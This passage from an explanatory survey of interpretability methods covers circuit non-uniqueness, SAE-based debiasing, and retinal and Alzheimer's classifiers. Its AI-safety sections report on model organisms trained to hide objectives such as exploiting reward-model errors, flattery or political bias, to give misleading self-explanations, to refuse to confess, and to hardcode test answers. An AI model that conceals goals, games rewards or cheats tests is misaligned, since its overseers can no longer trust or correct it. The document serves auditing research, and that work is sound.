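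Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and many ways of interpreting the neurons in a single circuit. They also looked for two candidate algorithms in the network by swapping activations, much as in InterpBench training. Each algorithm matched with a perfect score in several places in the network. The researchers conclude that these explanations are not identifiable under the field's own criteria, by analogy with statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it.

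Allowing more complicated translations between activations and algorithms makes a match between them less informative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that, without some limit on the translation, a researcher can match a network to almost any algorithm, so the match means nothing.

Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates with a model that has two sufficient pathways. In a simple version, components *A* and *B* both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. On ordinary inputs, *A* alone, *B* alone and the pair all reproduce the output. Choosing the smallest circuit excludes the pair, which is the only complete answer, and leaves *A* and *B* tied. Setting *A* to 1 while the input is 0 makes the model output 1, but the circuit with only *B* predicts 0.

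The problem also occurs in language models, where two circuits can both preserve the model's performance on a task but share few connections. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this strong non-uniqueness. Conversely, in some of the Gemma 2 models that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined, one common method selected exactly the same components for a logic task and for a task about who receives something in a sentence. A list of those components can't explain what distinguishes the two tasks, although the components may be connected differently for each task.

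Results from Makou and colleagues are partly reassuring. They gave five language models a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and also between repeated extractions with the same kind of token. But circuits extracted with one kind of token worked well on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Each model apparently had one mechanism with some redundant connections, and the extraction method kept different ones each time.

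To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed that the two rules used different components, and their tests detected the difference. This is a good reason to believe the negative result, at least for whole components, but it does not address the "exclusive or" example, where the competing explanations describe different algorithms.

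Whether two networks appear to share a circuit can depend on how their parts are ranked and compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026), Sheng and Fu trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Some networks were ordinary, and others were sparse, with most of their weights fixed at zero. The ten most important attention heads in an ordinary network and a sparse one overlapped heavily, but the overlap fell sharply when ties between equally important heads were broken at random. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

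In the extreme case, all 128 heads in a layer are equally important. Two networks will then share all ten of their "top" heads if the software always lists tied heads in the same order, but fewer than one on average if it orders them randomly.

Some of Sheng and Fu's findings held up better. Certain components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine two rules but not in the circuits for either rule alone. Removing these components from a sparse network lowered its accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on single-rule proofs. Sheng and Fu had predicted what a component was for and then tested the prediction on tasks where it should and shouldn't matter.

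*Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind such claims. For instance, a researcher who swaps activations to find a circuit assumes that the chosen components include every pathway that matters and that the swap does not activate a dormant one. Stating these assumptions would let readers judge whether they are reasonable, but would not show that they are true.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether explanations have to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it. This is often enough for someone looking for shortcuts. For example, if every circuit that fits a horse classifier includes a path from the copyright tag to the answer, the developer doesn't need to know which circuit is the real one. If only some of them include that path, the developer has to find an input or an intervention on which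 the circuits disagree.

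## Does looking inside add anything to testing from outside?

Researchers confirmed most of the shortcuts described so far by changing the inputs and watching the outputs. Such tests take little effort, and they don't depend on an explanation method being right. Circuits and SAEs are therefore worth using only if they reveal something these tests miss, or find the same things with less effort.

Outside tests fail when nobody has an input on which the right rule and the wrong rule give different answers. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Samuel Marks turned this situation into a general problem, which he called discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers *C*₁ and *C*₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs *A* if

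*C*₁(*x*) = *C*₂(*x*) for every *x* in *A*.

One network does the intended task well everywhere, and the other does a different task that has the same answers on *A*. An investigator is given both and must work out which is which. In the horse example, *A* would be the original collection, where the hooves rule and the tag rule always agree.

In the strict version of the problem, the investigator has no data for the task from outside *A*. In the relaxed version, the investigator also gets inputs from outside *A*, but not their correct labels. The relaxed version would be easy in the horse example, because anyone who saw the two classifiers disagree about an untagged horse could tell which was right.

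Testing from outside is much harder when people cannot check the answer. Marks gives the example of a diamond in a vault with a camera. One classifier predicts whether the diamond is in the vault, and the other predicts whether it appears on the camera. They agree until somebody tampers with the camera. The investigator may then see them disagree, but the picture shows a diamond whether or not the diamond is there.

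### Nurses and professors

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues tried a small case of the strict problem, with one suspect classifier instead of a pair. They used only the biographies of male professors and female nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They ran these through Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and trained a linear classifier on its activations to separate professors from nurses.

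They also kept a balanced set, with men and women from both professions, to check the result. On this set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

These two figures also show how well the classifier would have done in an ordinary test. In half of the balanced set, gender and profession point to the same answer, as they did in training. In the other half they point to opposite answers. Let *a* be the accuracy in the first half, and let *g* be how often the classifier follows gender in the second. Then

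(*a* + *g*) / 2 = 0.874 and (*a* + 1 − *g*) / 2 = 0.619,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.99 and *g* ≈ 0.76. More biographies of male professors and female nurses would have shown a classifier that was 99% accurate, although it got about three quarters of the female professors and male nurses wrong.

Marks and colleagues looked for the problem with a method they call SHIFT:

1. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia's layers.
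2. They estimated how much the classifier's error on the original biographies would change if each SAE feature were set to zero. This left 67 features with a large effect.
3. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made the model more likely to produce, then judged whether it was relevant to the profession.
4. They set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biographies with those features still at zero.

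Of the 67 features, 55 seemed to concern gender. One responded to female names. Another had no clear pattern in the texts that activated it, but it made words such as "himself", "beard" and "bald" more likely. The list gave reason to suspect that the classifier was using gender before anyone had repaired it or tested it on a male nurse.

The table gives the results on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for profession among the four combinations of gender and profession.

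| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Rival method (concept bottleneck probing) | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Best neurons removed, using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

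After retraining, the classifier did as well on average as one trained on balanced data, although its training set still contained no male nurses or female professors. Removing single neurons worked much worse, even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose them. SAEs often miss rare features in tests where the true features are known, but gender is so common in biographies that it was probably easy to find.

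### Deleting "he" and "she"

The biographies may have been too easy in another way. The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that this classifier can be repaired without an SAE. Its author deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies, then trained a linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia. The new classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% on the worst group.

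The choice of layer mattered. On the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, deleting the words gave 86.5%, well below SHIFT's 93.1%. A developer without balanced data would have had no obvious way to know that the early layer was better.

But the post also shows that much of SHIFT's own success came from removing features for individual words. Ten of the 55 features came from the SAE at the start of the network, where the activations represent little more than the separate words. Removing only those ten gave 85.6%, slightly better than the 84% from removing the other 45. So the experiment gives little reason to think SHIFT would work on a concept that the model has to infer from a whole passage.

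An investigator could also have exposed this shortcut from outside by changing "she" to "he" in a nurse's biography and checking whether the classifier's answer changed. The strict problem forbids this test because it creates an input outside *A* whose correct label is obvious, but a developer could still run it.

SHIFT's main advantage is that, unlike the deletion and the swap, it doesn't require somebody to think of gender first. But almost anyone would think of gender when given male professors and female nurses, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person would recognise a less familiar cue in a list of features.

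### True, or believed by smart people?

Marks himself doubts that the method would work on harder cases. Suppose one classifier judges whether a statement is true, another judges whether smart people would believe it, and the two agree on every statement that people can check. He expects that an SAE would find the influential features in both, but that the person in step 3 would be unable to tell those features apart. The first classifier might have a feature for "true" and the second a feature for "true according to smart people", and both features would respond in the same way to any text that a person can check. Telling the features apart would therefore be as hard as telling the classifiers apart.

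As with the neuron that could have been detecting doctors or men, the answer depends on having examples in which the two descriptions differ.

The biography experiment may have benefited from such examples. One commenter objected that the SAEs were trained on a huge general collection of text, which surely mentions male nurses and female professors. People also used that text to interpret the features. The experiment may therefore be closer to the relaxed problem than to the strict one.

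Marks replied that the original biographies would have been enough, because a feature that is active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise in them. The biographies could not rule out that the feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but he considers that far-fetched, which seems right for pronouns. He accepts that this kind of ambiguity could become a serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviour, where the unlikely-sounding description may be the correct one.

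He is more hopeful about the vault. A classifier that predicts what the camera shows must depend on something about the camera, while a classifier that tracks the diamond need not. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* starts from a similar idea, that tampering with a sensor produces good readings through a very different mechanism from the normal one. An investigator might recognise a feature for cameras as suspicious without deciding which of two nearly identical ideas it represents.

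### Models that answer questions about themselves

An investigator can also test a language model from outside by asking it questions. A model with a hidden rule may state the rule in response to the right question. This complicates experiments on explanation methods, because an investigator who finds the rule using both a chat window and an SAE may have been able to find it through chat alone. The SAE's contribution is only what it adds to a black-box baseline, which is what an investigator can find out from inputs and outputs alone, including by asking the model.

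In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a testbed for this comparison. They planted rules in 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each copy answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. The input always has ten fields, which for a car include the brand, colour, price and whether it is new or used.

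Each rule is a decision tree of depth one to four. A tree of depth two might first check whether the car is used, then answer yes below $20,000 if it is and below $60,000 if it isn't. A tree of depth *d* uses exactly *d* of the ten fields but contains 2ᵈ − 1 tests, so a tree of depth four has 15. The researchers trained each copy on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

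They also controlled what the models say about themselves, by training them in three ways:

- Some learned to add a faithful explanation, such as "yes, because condition = Used".
- Some learned only to answer yes or no.
- Some learned to add a misleading explanation, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

An investigator then receives ten random inputs with the model's answers and must predict the model's answers to 90 others. The investigator is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 writes a rule based on the ten examples, and GPT-4.1 applies it to the new inputs. Different versions of the investigator also receive the output of one tool, calculated on the same ten inputs. To ask the model being studied for its reasons, the researchers start its reply with the answer it gave and the word "because", then let it continue.

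### The most that a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the value of looking inside. Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's explanation of itself, *W* the output of an inside tool, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Write Acc\* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor. Then

0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

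*I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer to someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. The left side holds because a perfect predictor can ignore extra information, so it never loses by receiving it. If the model has already stated its whole rule truthfully, the answer to any new input follows from *V* and *X*, so *I* is zero and no tool that looks inside the model can help.

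Otherwise, the limit is not very restrictive. For a gain of five percentage points, *I* must be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits per answer, so a tool that reveals very little could still be useful.

The formula also applies only to perfect predictors. A tool may help a real investigator by drawing attention to something already in the ten examples, or it may distract them and make them do worse. So a measured gain does not prove that the tool supplied new information.

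### What the investigators found

The table gives the percentage of the model's new answers that each investigator predicted correctly. The three columns involve different models, so only comparisons within a column are fair. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way, but the differences between investigators are more reliable than you would infer from those intervals, because every investigator saw the same models and examples.

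| What the investigator had besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP, short for relevance patching, scores the input fields with a modified gradient calculation that uses rules from LRP. The logit lens translates the activations in each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The SAE investigator received the features that most influenced the answer, with a short description of each. Circuit tracing gave a graph of how features influence one another and the answer.

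When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked best, at 81.8% against 79.4% for RelP. The models described only the branch of the tree that led to the answer, and the researchers cut the explanations off after ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which probably lowered the score. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, RelP worked best, beating the examples alone by 4.7 and 3.7 points respectively. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing made little difference or did slightly worse than no tool.

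Two other outside methods make RelP's advantage look smaller. Asking the models that had no training in explanation gave 76.4%, so on those models RelP leads the better of the two outside investigators by 3.3 points. The researchers also wrote an ordinary program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, where RelP scored 78.7%. The researchers built in the fact that the rule was a decision tree, an advantage nobody would have with a real model. Still, the result shows that GPT-5.1 could have got more out of the examples.

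Accuracy also understates what RelP contributed. To predict an answer, the investigator needs the exact thresholds, which ten examples rarely reveal, but someone looking for a shortcut mainly wants to know which fields the model uses. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score that compares the fields in the investigator's rule with those that affect the model's output. Without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, against 68.0% for the voting program, 65.7% for asking and 61.6% for the examples alone. With misleading explanations, it scored 75.6%, against 70.7% for the voting program. On trees of depth four, RelP raised the F1 score from 34.0% to 56.7%, while accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

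RelP also helped more when there were fewer examples. With three examples instead of ten, it was about ten points more accurate than the examples alone. Developers can usually run their own model as often as they like, on inputs they choose. By changing one field at a time, they would soon find out which fields matter. The researchers made their answer key for the fields in much the same way, by giving each field 10,000 random values and checking whether the output changed. Pando therefore measures the value of looking inside when outside tests are scarce, as they might be if each one required an expensive experiment.

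### Why gradients helped

Every tool in Pando had access to the model's internal activity, yet only the two gradient methods helped consistently. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues converted the output of several tools into a score for each field, using the 80 car models with no training in explanation. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from each of three sources: which field it was, what value it had, and whether it was part of the model's rule. Only variation from the third source helps an investigator work out how the model decides.

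| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features with the most influence | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and the distinctive SAE features mostly reflected what the text was about. The feature descriptions mentioned the car's condition an average of 123 times when the rule used it and 110 times when it didn't. They never mentioned the colour, even when the rule depended on it. An investigator who saw "condition" at the top of every list would learn that the text described the car's condition, but little about whether the rule used it.

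Gradients avoid this problem. If the rule ignores the colour, changing it has almost no effect, so the gradient for the colour should be small no matter how often the word appears.

The most influential SAE features are also identified using gradients, but they fail for a different reason. Their descriptions hardly ever mention the fields. For a car model that tested only whether the car was used, the descriptions included "code structure and related programming concepts" and "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". This may be partly because the SAEs were trained on the original Gemma, before anyone planted a rule in it. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the car models' training to keep them closer to the original, but the SAEs did no better. Training new SAEs on the altered models would be a more direct test.

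Circuit tracing's failure is harder to explain because the analysis did not include it. Its graphs were so large that the researchers had to shorten them to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's input. The information may have been missing from the shortened graphs, or GPT-5.1 may not have found it.

Gradients succeed here, although many heatmaps did poorly on images. This testbed is easier for gradients because the fields appear to vary independently, so suppressor variables would not help a model, and because no field stands out as a bright watermark does in a photograph. The results may not hold for inputs with overlapping cues.

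Zhong and colleagues also let a coding agent, Claude Code, try to improve the investigator for about 25 hours. It tested 78 versions, including ones with SAE features and attention weights. The best was one or two points more accurate than RelP, and the agent found no new source of useful information.

### An audit with a hidden objective

Planted decision trees are far simpler than the problems that worry developers of large language models. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a more realistic exercise, in which investigators knew only that something might be wrong with a model.

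Developers often train chatbots to get high scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements. Researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it never to disclose this objective.

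Four teams who did not know any of this investigated the model. Three found the answer through a small set of training documents about the errors. The fourth, the only team without access to the training data, failed.

The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active SAE features until it found one that responded to the documents about reward models. The researchers found the documents just as well by searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence. So although the SAE search had at first looked like a way to extract hidden information from the model, finding these documents did not require looking inside it.

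SAEs did better when the investigator had only a strange output to start from. Their advantage over searching for similar texts was that they could connect the output to a cause that doesn't resemble it. In one example, the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the data for similar texts returns more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models. Switching these features on and off changed whether the chocolate appeared.

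Outside methods were effective too. When the researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation, its output concealed less and sometimes included revealing questions about the model's own behaviour. Anthropic concludes that the study does not settle whether SAEs and similar tools are useful for audits in practice. It was unlikely to, because it had only four teams and a cache of documents that explained everything.

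### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They made four versions for each behaviour, training two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder method for one of each pair and a stricter method for the other.

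Sheshadri and colleagues found that this stricter training cut the confession rate from about 51% to about 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% in models trained on conversations.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a suspect model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeds if any of them is right. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best addition was an outside tool in which another language model writes many text openings for the suspect model to complete, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Similar tools reached 53.2% by having the suspect model write users' messages and 51.6% by having it continue replies that someone else had begun.

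The inside tools helped only with the easier models. For models trained on documents and then trained not to confess by the milder method, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an inside tool. For models given the stricter training, the rate fell by nearly four points. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit with any kind of model. Pushing the model's activations toward "honesty" reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

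One exception was among the models that had learned to be sceptical of laws regulating AI. The investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. But two of the outside tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

The comparison is a little unfair to the inside tools. A second language model wrote varied inputs for the three best outside tools. Without that help, the same three tools did no better than chat, and the investigator never used the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The SAEs and the logit lens worked from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour. A helper that chose inputs for the SAEs might have improved their results too.

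Even good evidence did not always help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE showed clearly relevant features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. People had a similar problem with explanations of dog classifiers, which they tended to trust unless somebody had warned them about shortcuts. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same features.

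AuditBench also doesn't establish how much of the success comes from models that still reveal their hidden behaviour. Unlike Pando, it doesn't control what the models say about their behaviour or limit the investigator to a fixed set of inputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often an investigator discovered it from outside, which suggests that such disclosure matters a great deal. The correlation could partly reflect how strong each bias was, since a model with a stronger bias may both show it more clearly in its behaviour and state it more often.

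## What can be learned from a classifier that uses cues nobody knew about?

A radiologist who learns that a classifier relies on a hospital tag knows that something is wrong, because a tag doesn't cause disease. That judgement depends on knowing how the task should be done. For some tasks, the labels are certain and the classifier predicts them well, but no expert knows what in the input indicates the answer. The classifier may have found a fact about the body that medicine had missed, or it may have learned to recognise which camera the clinic used. Both would produce a high score and a cue that nobody expected, so they look the same at first.

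### Men's and women's retinas

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a network on nearly 1.8 million such photographs and found that it could tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye doctors could not do this and had not known it was possible.

Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.93 with photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Their network was right 86.5% of the time on those photographs and 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Poplin and colleagues had also used UK Biobank photographs,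 so the hospital result is better evidence that the cue is not specific to one collection.

Attempts to locate the cue gave different results. Poplin and colleagues' heatmaps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the pictures and the blood vessels in 71%. Another group found evidence for "male" mostly at the disc and for "female" mostly at the macula, the central area of the retina. Korot and colleagues suspected the fovea, the centre of the macula, because their network did worse on eyes with disease there (69.4%) than on healthy eyes (85.4%). *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* contrasts this with Munk and colleagues' finding that the optic disc was informative. But Munk and colleagues also report, in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, that cross-sections near the fovea predicted sex better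 than those further out.

These findings could all be true, since sex may affect several parts of the retina. But knowing the region doesn't identify the cue. If the region is the optic disc, the cue could be the disc's size, colour or shape, or the vessels that cross it, and an ophthalmologist can't use the information without knowing which.

### From heatmaps to measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) treated explanations as a source of ideas to test, not as evidence. They trained a network to predict sex from 4,746 photographs of eyes, leaving out diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. It reached an AUROC of 0.66 on photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on those from Vancouver General Hospital. A second network, trained on shuffled labels,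 did no better than guessing.

They then looked at two kinds of picture. The first were heatmaps from Guided GradCAM, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. These heatmaps are weak evidence by themselves, because Guided GradCAM did badly in the tests with random weights. The disc and vessels also have the sharpest edges in a retinal photograph, so an edge detector would outline them too.

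The other pictures were more specific. Software made them by altering a photograph step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The male versions gained thick tubes that looked like vessels, and the optic disc became sharper, while in the female versions the disc faded.

The researchers used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses, each that a particular quantity is higher or lower in men than in women. For example, they hypothesized that men's vessels have more branches and that the ring around the optic disc is darker in men. They measured each quantity without the sex classifier. Separate software traced the vessels, and an ophthalmologist supervised the marking of the disc and fovea. They tested the hypotheses on 100 new photographs, then retested the promising ones on another 400, correcting for the number of tests.

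The table gives the effect sizes, meaning the difference between the male and female averages divided by the typical spread within one sex.

| Measurement | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches in the vessel network | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Nodes, where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
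| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |
| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | no |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |

Every effect shrank, most of them by more than two thirds, as one should expect from the design. With 100 photographs, an effect had to be larger than about 0.33 to count as significant. All five confirmed effects are smaller than that, so they passed the first round only because chance had exaggerated them. A real effect of 0.25 would pass only about a third of the time, so the first round probably discarded some real differences too. The published results also show a tenth significant measurement, vessel coverage of the macula, which the researchers left out of the second round by oversight. The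 macula is one of the regions that other groups had suspected.

Two of the five confirmations, those for total vessel length and coverage of the upper outer quarter, would have missed the significance threshold with two-sided tests. The published *p*-values match one-sided tests, which are reasonable here because the hypotheses predicted a direction. The tests also treat the 400 photographs as independent, although *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, shows that they came from 297 patients.

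The earlier version also examines another possible explanation for the dark ring. Some healthy eyes have harmless irregularities around the optic disc, such as a crescent of pigment. When the researchers excluded every photograph with such an irregularity, the effect fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and narrowly missed significance. They attribute this to the smaller sample, which is plausible, although pigment crescents may account for a little of the difference.

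### Teaching the cue to people

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs could learn to see the difference. In each trial, a participant saw one male and one female retina and chose the male one. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, both close to chance. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice trials with feedback. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

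These scores can be compared with the network's AUROC of 0.66 and 0.73 because each trial paired one man with one woman. The researchers conclude that people may have learned everything the explanations extracted from the network.

The confirmed features may not be enough to explain the improvement, however. If a feature follows a bell curve in each sex and has an effect size of *d*, someone who uses only that feature will choose correctly with probability

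Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the number of nodes this gives 58%. If all five features were independent, a person who measured and combined them perfectly would reach 65%. They overlap heavily, since an eye with more branches will have more nodes, so the true limit is probably lower. People who looked at the pictures for a few seconds did slightly better than that. They may have picked up something else from the feedback, or judged the vessels better than the software did. A group that had practised with feedback but heard nothing about vessels would have shown how much the named features contributed, but there was no such group.

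The measurements establish data ground truth, not model ground truth, so even a perfect result would not show that the network uses these features. The earlier version of the paper says the network must use them because the hypotheses came from the network, but that doesn't follow. A person shown a heatmap of any retina might well suggest counting the vessels, and if men's and women's vessels differ, the test will confirm the idea whatever the network relies on.

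### Is it the eye or the camera?

Camera differences are less likely to explain how a classifier tells men from women than how it tells sick people from healthy ones, because the same clinics photograph both sexes. The best evidence comes from a study of schoolchildren in which little changed except their age. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) photographed 53 boys and 56 girls from one Japanese school every autumn for four years with the same model of camera. They measured 54 features of each retina, such as the angles of the vessels and the colour around the optic disc, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict sex.

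| Average age | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.56 |
| 9.5 | 0.46 |
| 10.5 | 0.66 |
| 11.5 | 0.73 |

The signal appeared at about the age when puberty begins. A camera could produce this pattern only if the school had started photographing boys and girls differently when they were ten. The numbers are uncertain. The same team had earlier reported 0.63 for children aged 8.5, and at age 11.5 only five of the 54 features differed significantly, when chance alone would produce two or three. But girls' retinas were greener and bluer than boys', and Delavari and colleagues independently found that the area around the disc is brighter in women.

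Most of the information the networks use may still be unexplained. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), Yamashita and colleagues report that a model with 42 measured features predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.80 among adults over 40, well below Poplin and colleagues' 0.97. Part of the gap may come from the smaller dataset, which had 1,653 eyes compared with over a million photographs. The rest must come from features that nobody has measured, some of which could be artefacts. Eight years after the original result, Yamashita's team still calls the features behind the networks' success "elusive".

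In a later study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise sex in 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy. The heatmaps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, so the researchers suggest that the disease may threaten different parts of the retina in each sex. They call this a hypothesis and have not yet taken measurements to test it. The earlier study was at the same stage when it had 14 ideas, five of which survived testing.

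### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

A more recent case matters more to patients but is less certain. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a network with 7 billion weights trained on DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical marks that help to switch genes on and off. The company then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for looking inside networks, examined how the classifier worked and described the results in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026).

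Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation. Linear probes showed that the activations contained information on both methylation and fragment length. To find out which affected the classifier's answer, Goodfire trained an SAE and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

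The SAE was a BatchTopK, a type that did badly at recovering planted features. This would be a serious problem if the argument relied on the SAE alone, but Goodfire then tested fragment length without the network. It calculated seven statistics, such as the median length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. Goodfire ran selection software repeatedly on random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 candidates selected at least 90% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then predicted the diagnosis from those 11.

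With so many candidates and so few people, a good score on the original group is weak evidence. About 124 useless features would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Resampling doesn't solve this, because a coincidence among 81 people will recur in most resamples of the same 81. The test on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA, is therefore the important one. Goodfire built comparison models the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cells the fragments came from.

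| Features used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably predicts the diagnosis in OPTIMA, since its interval excludes 0.5, but its true performance could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. The intervals for length and methylation overlap so much that the claim that length generalises better is still tentative.

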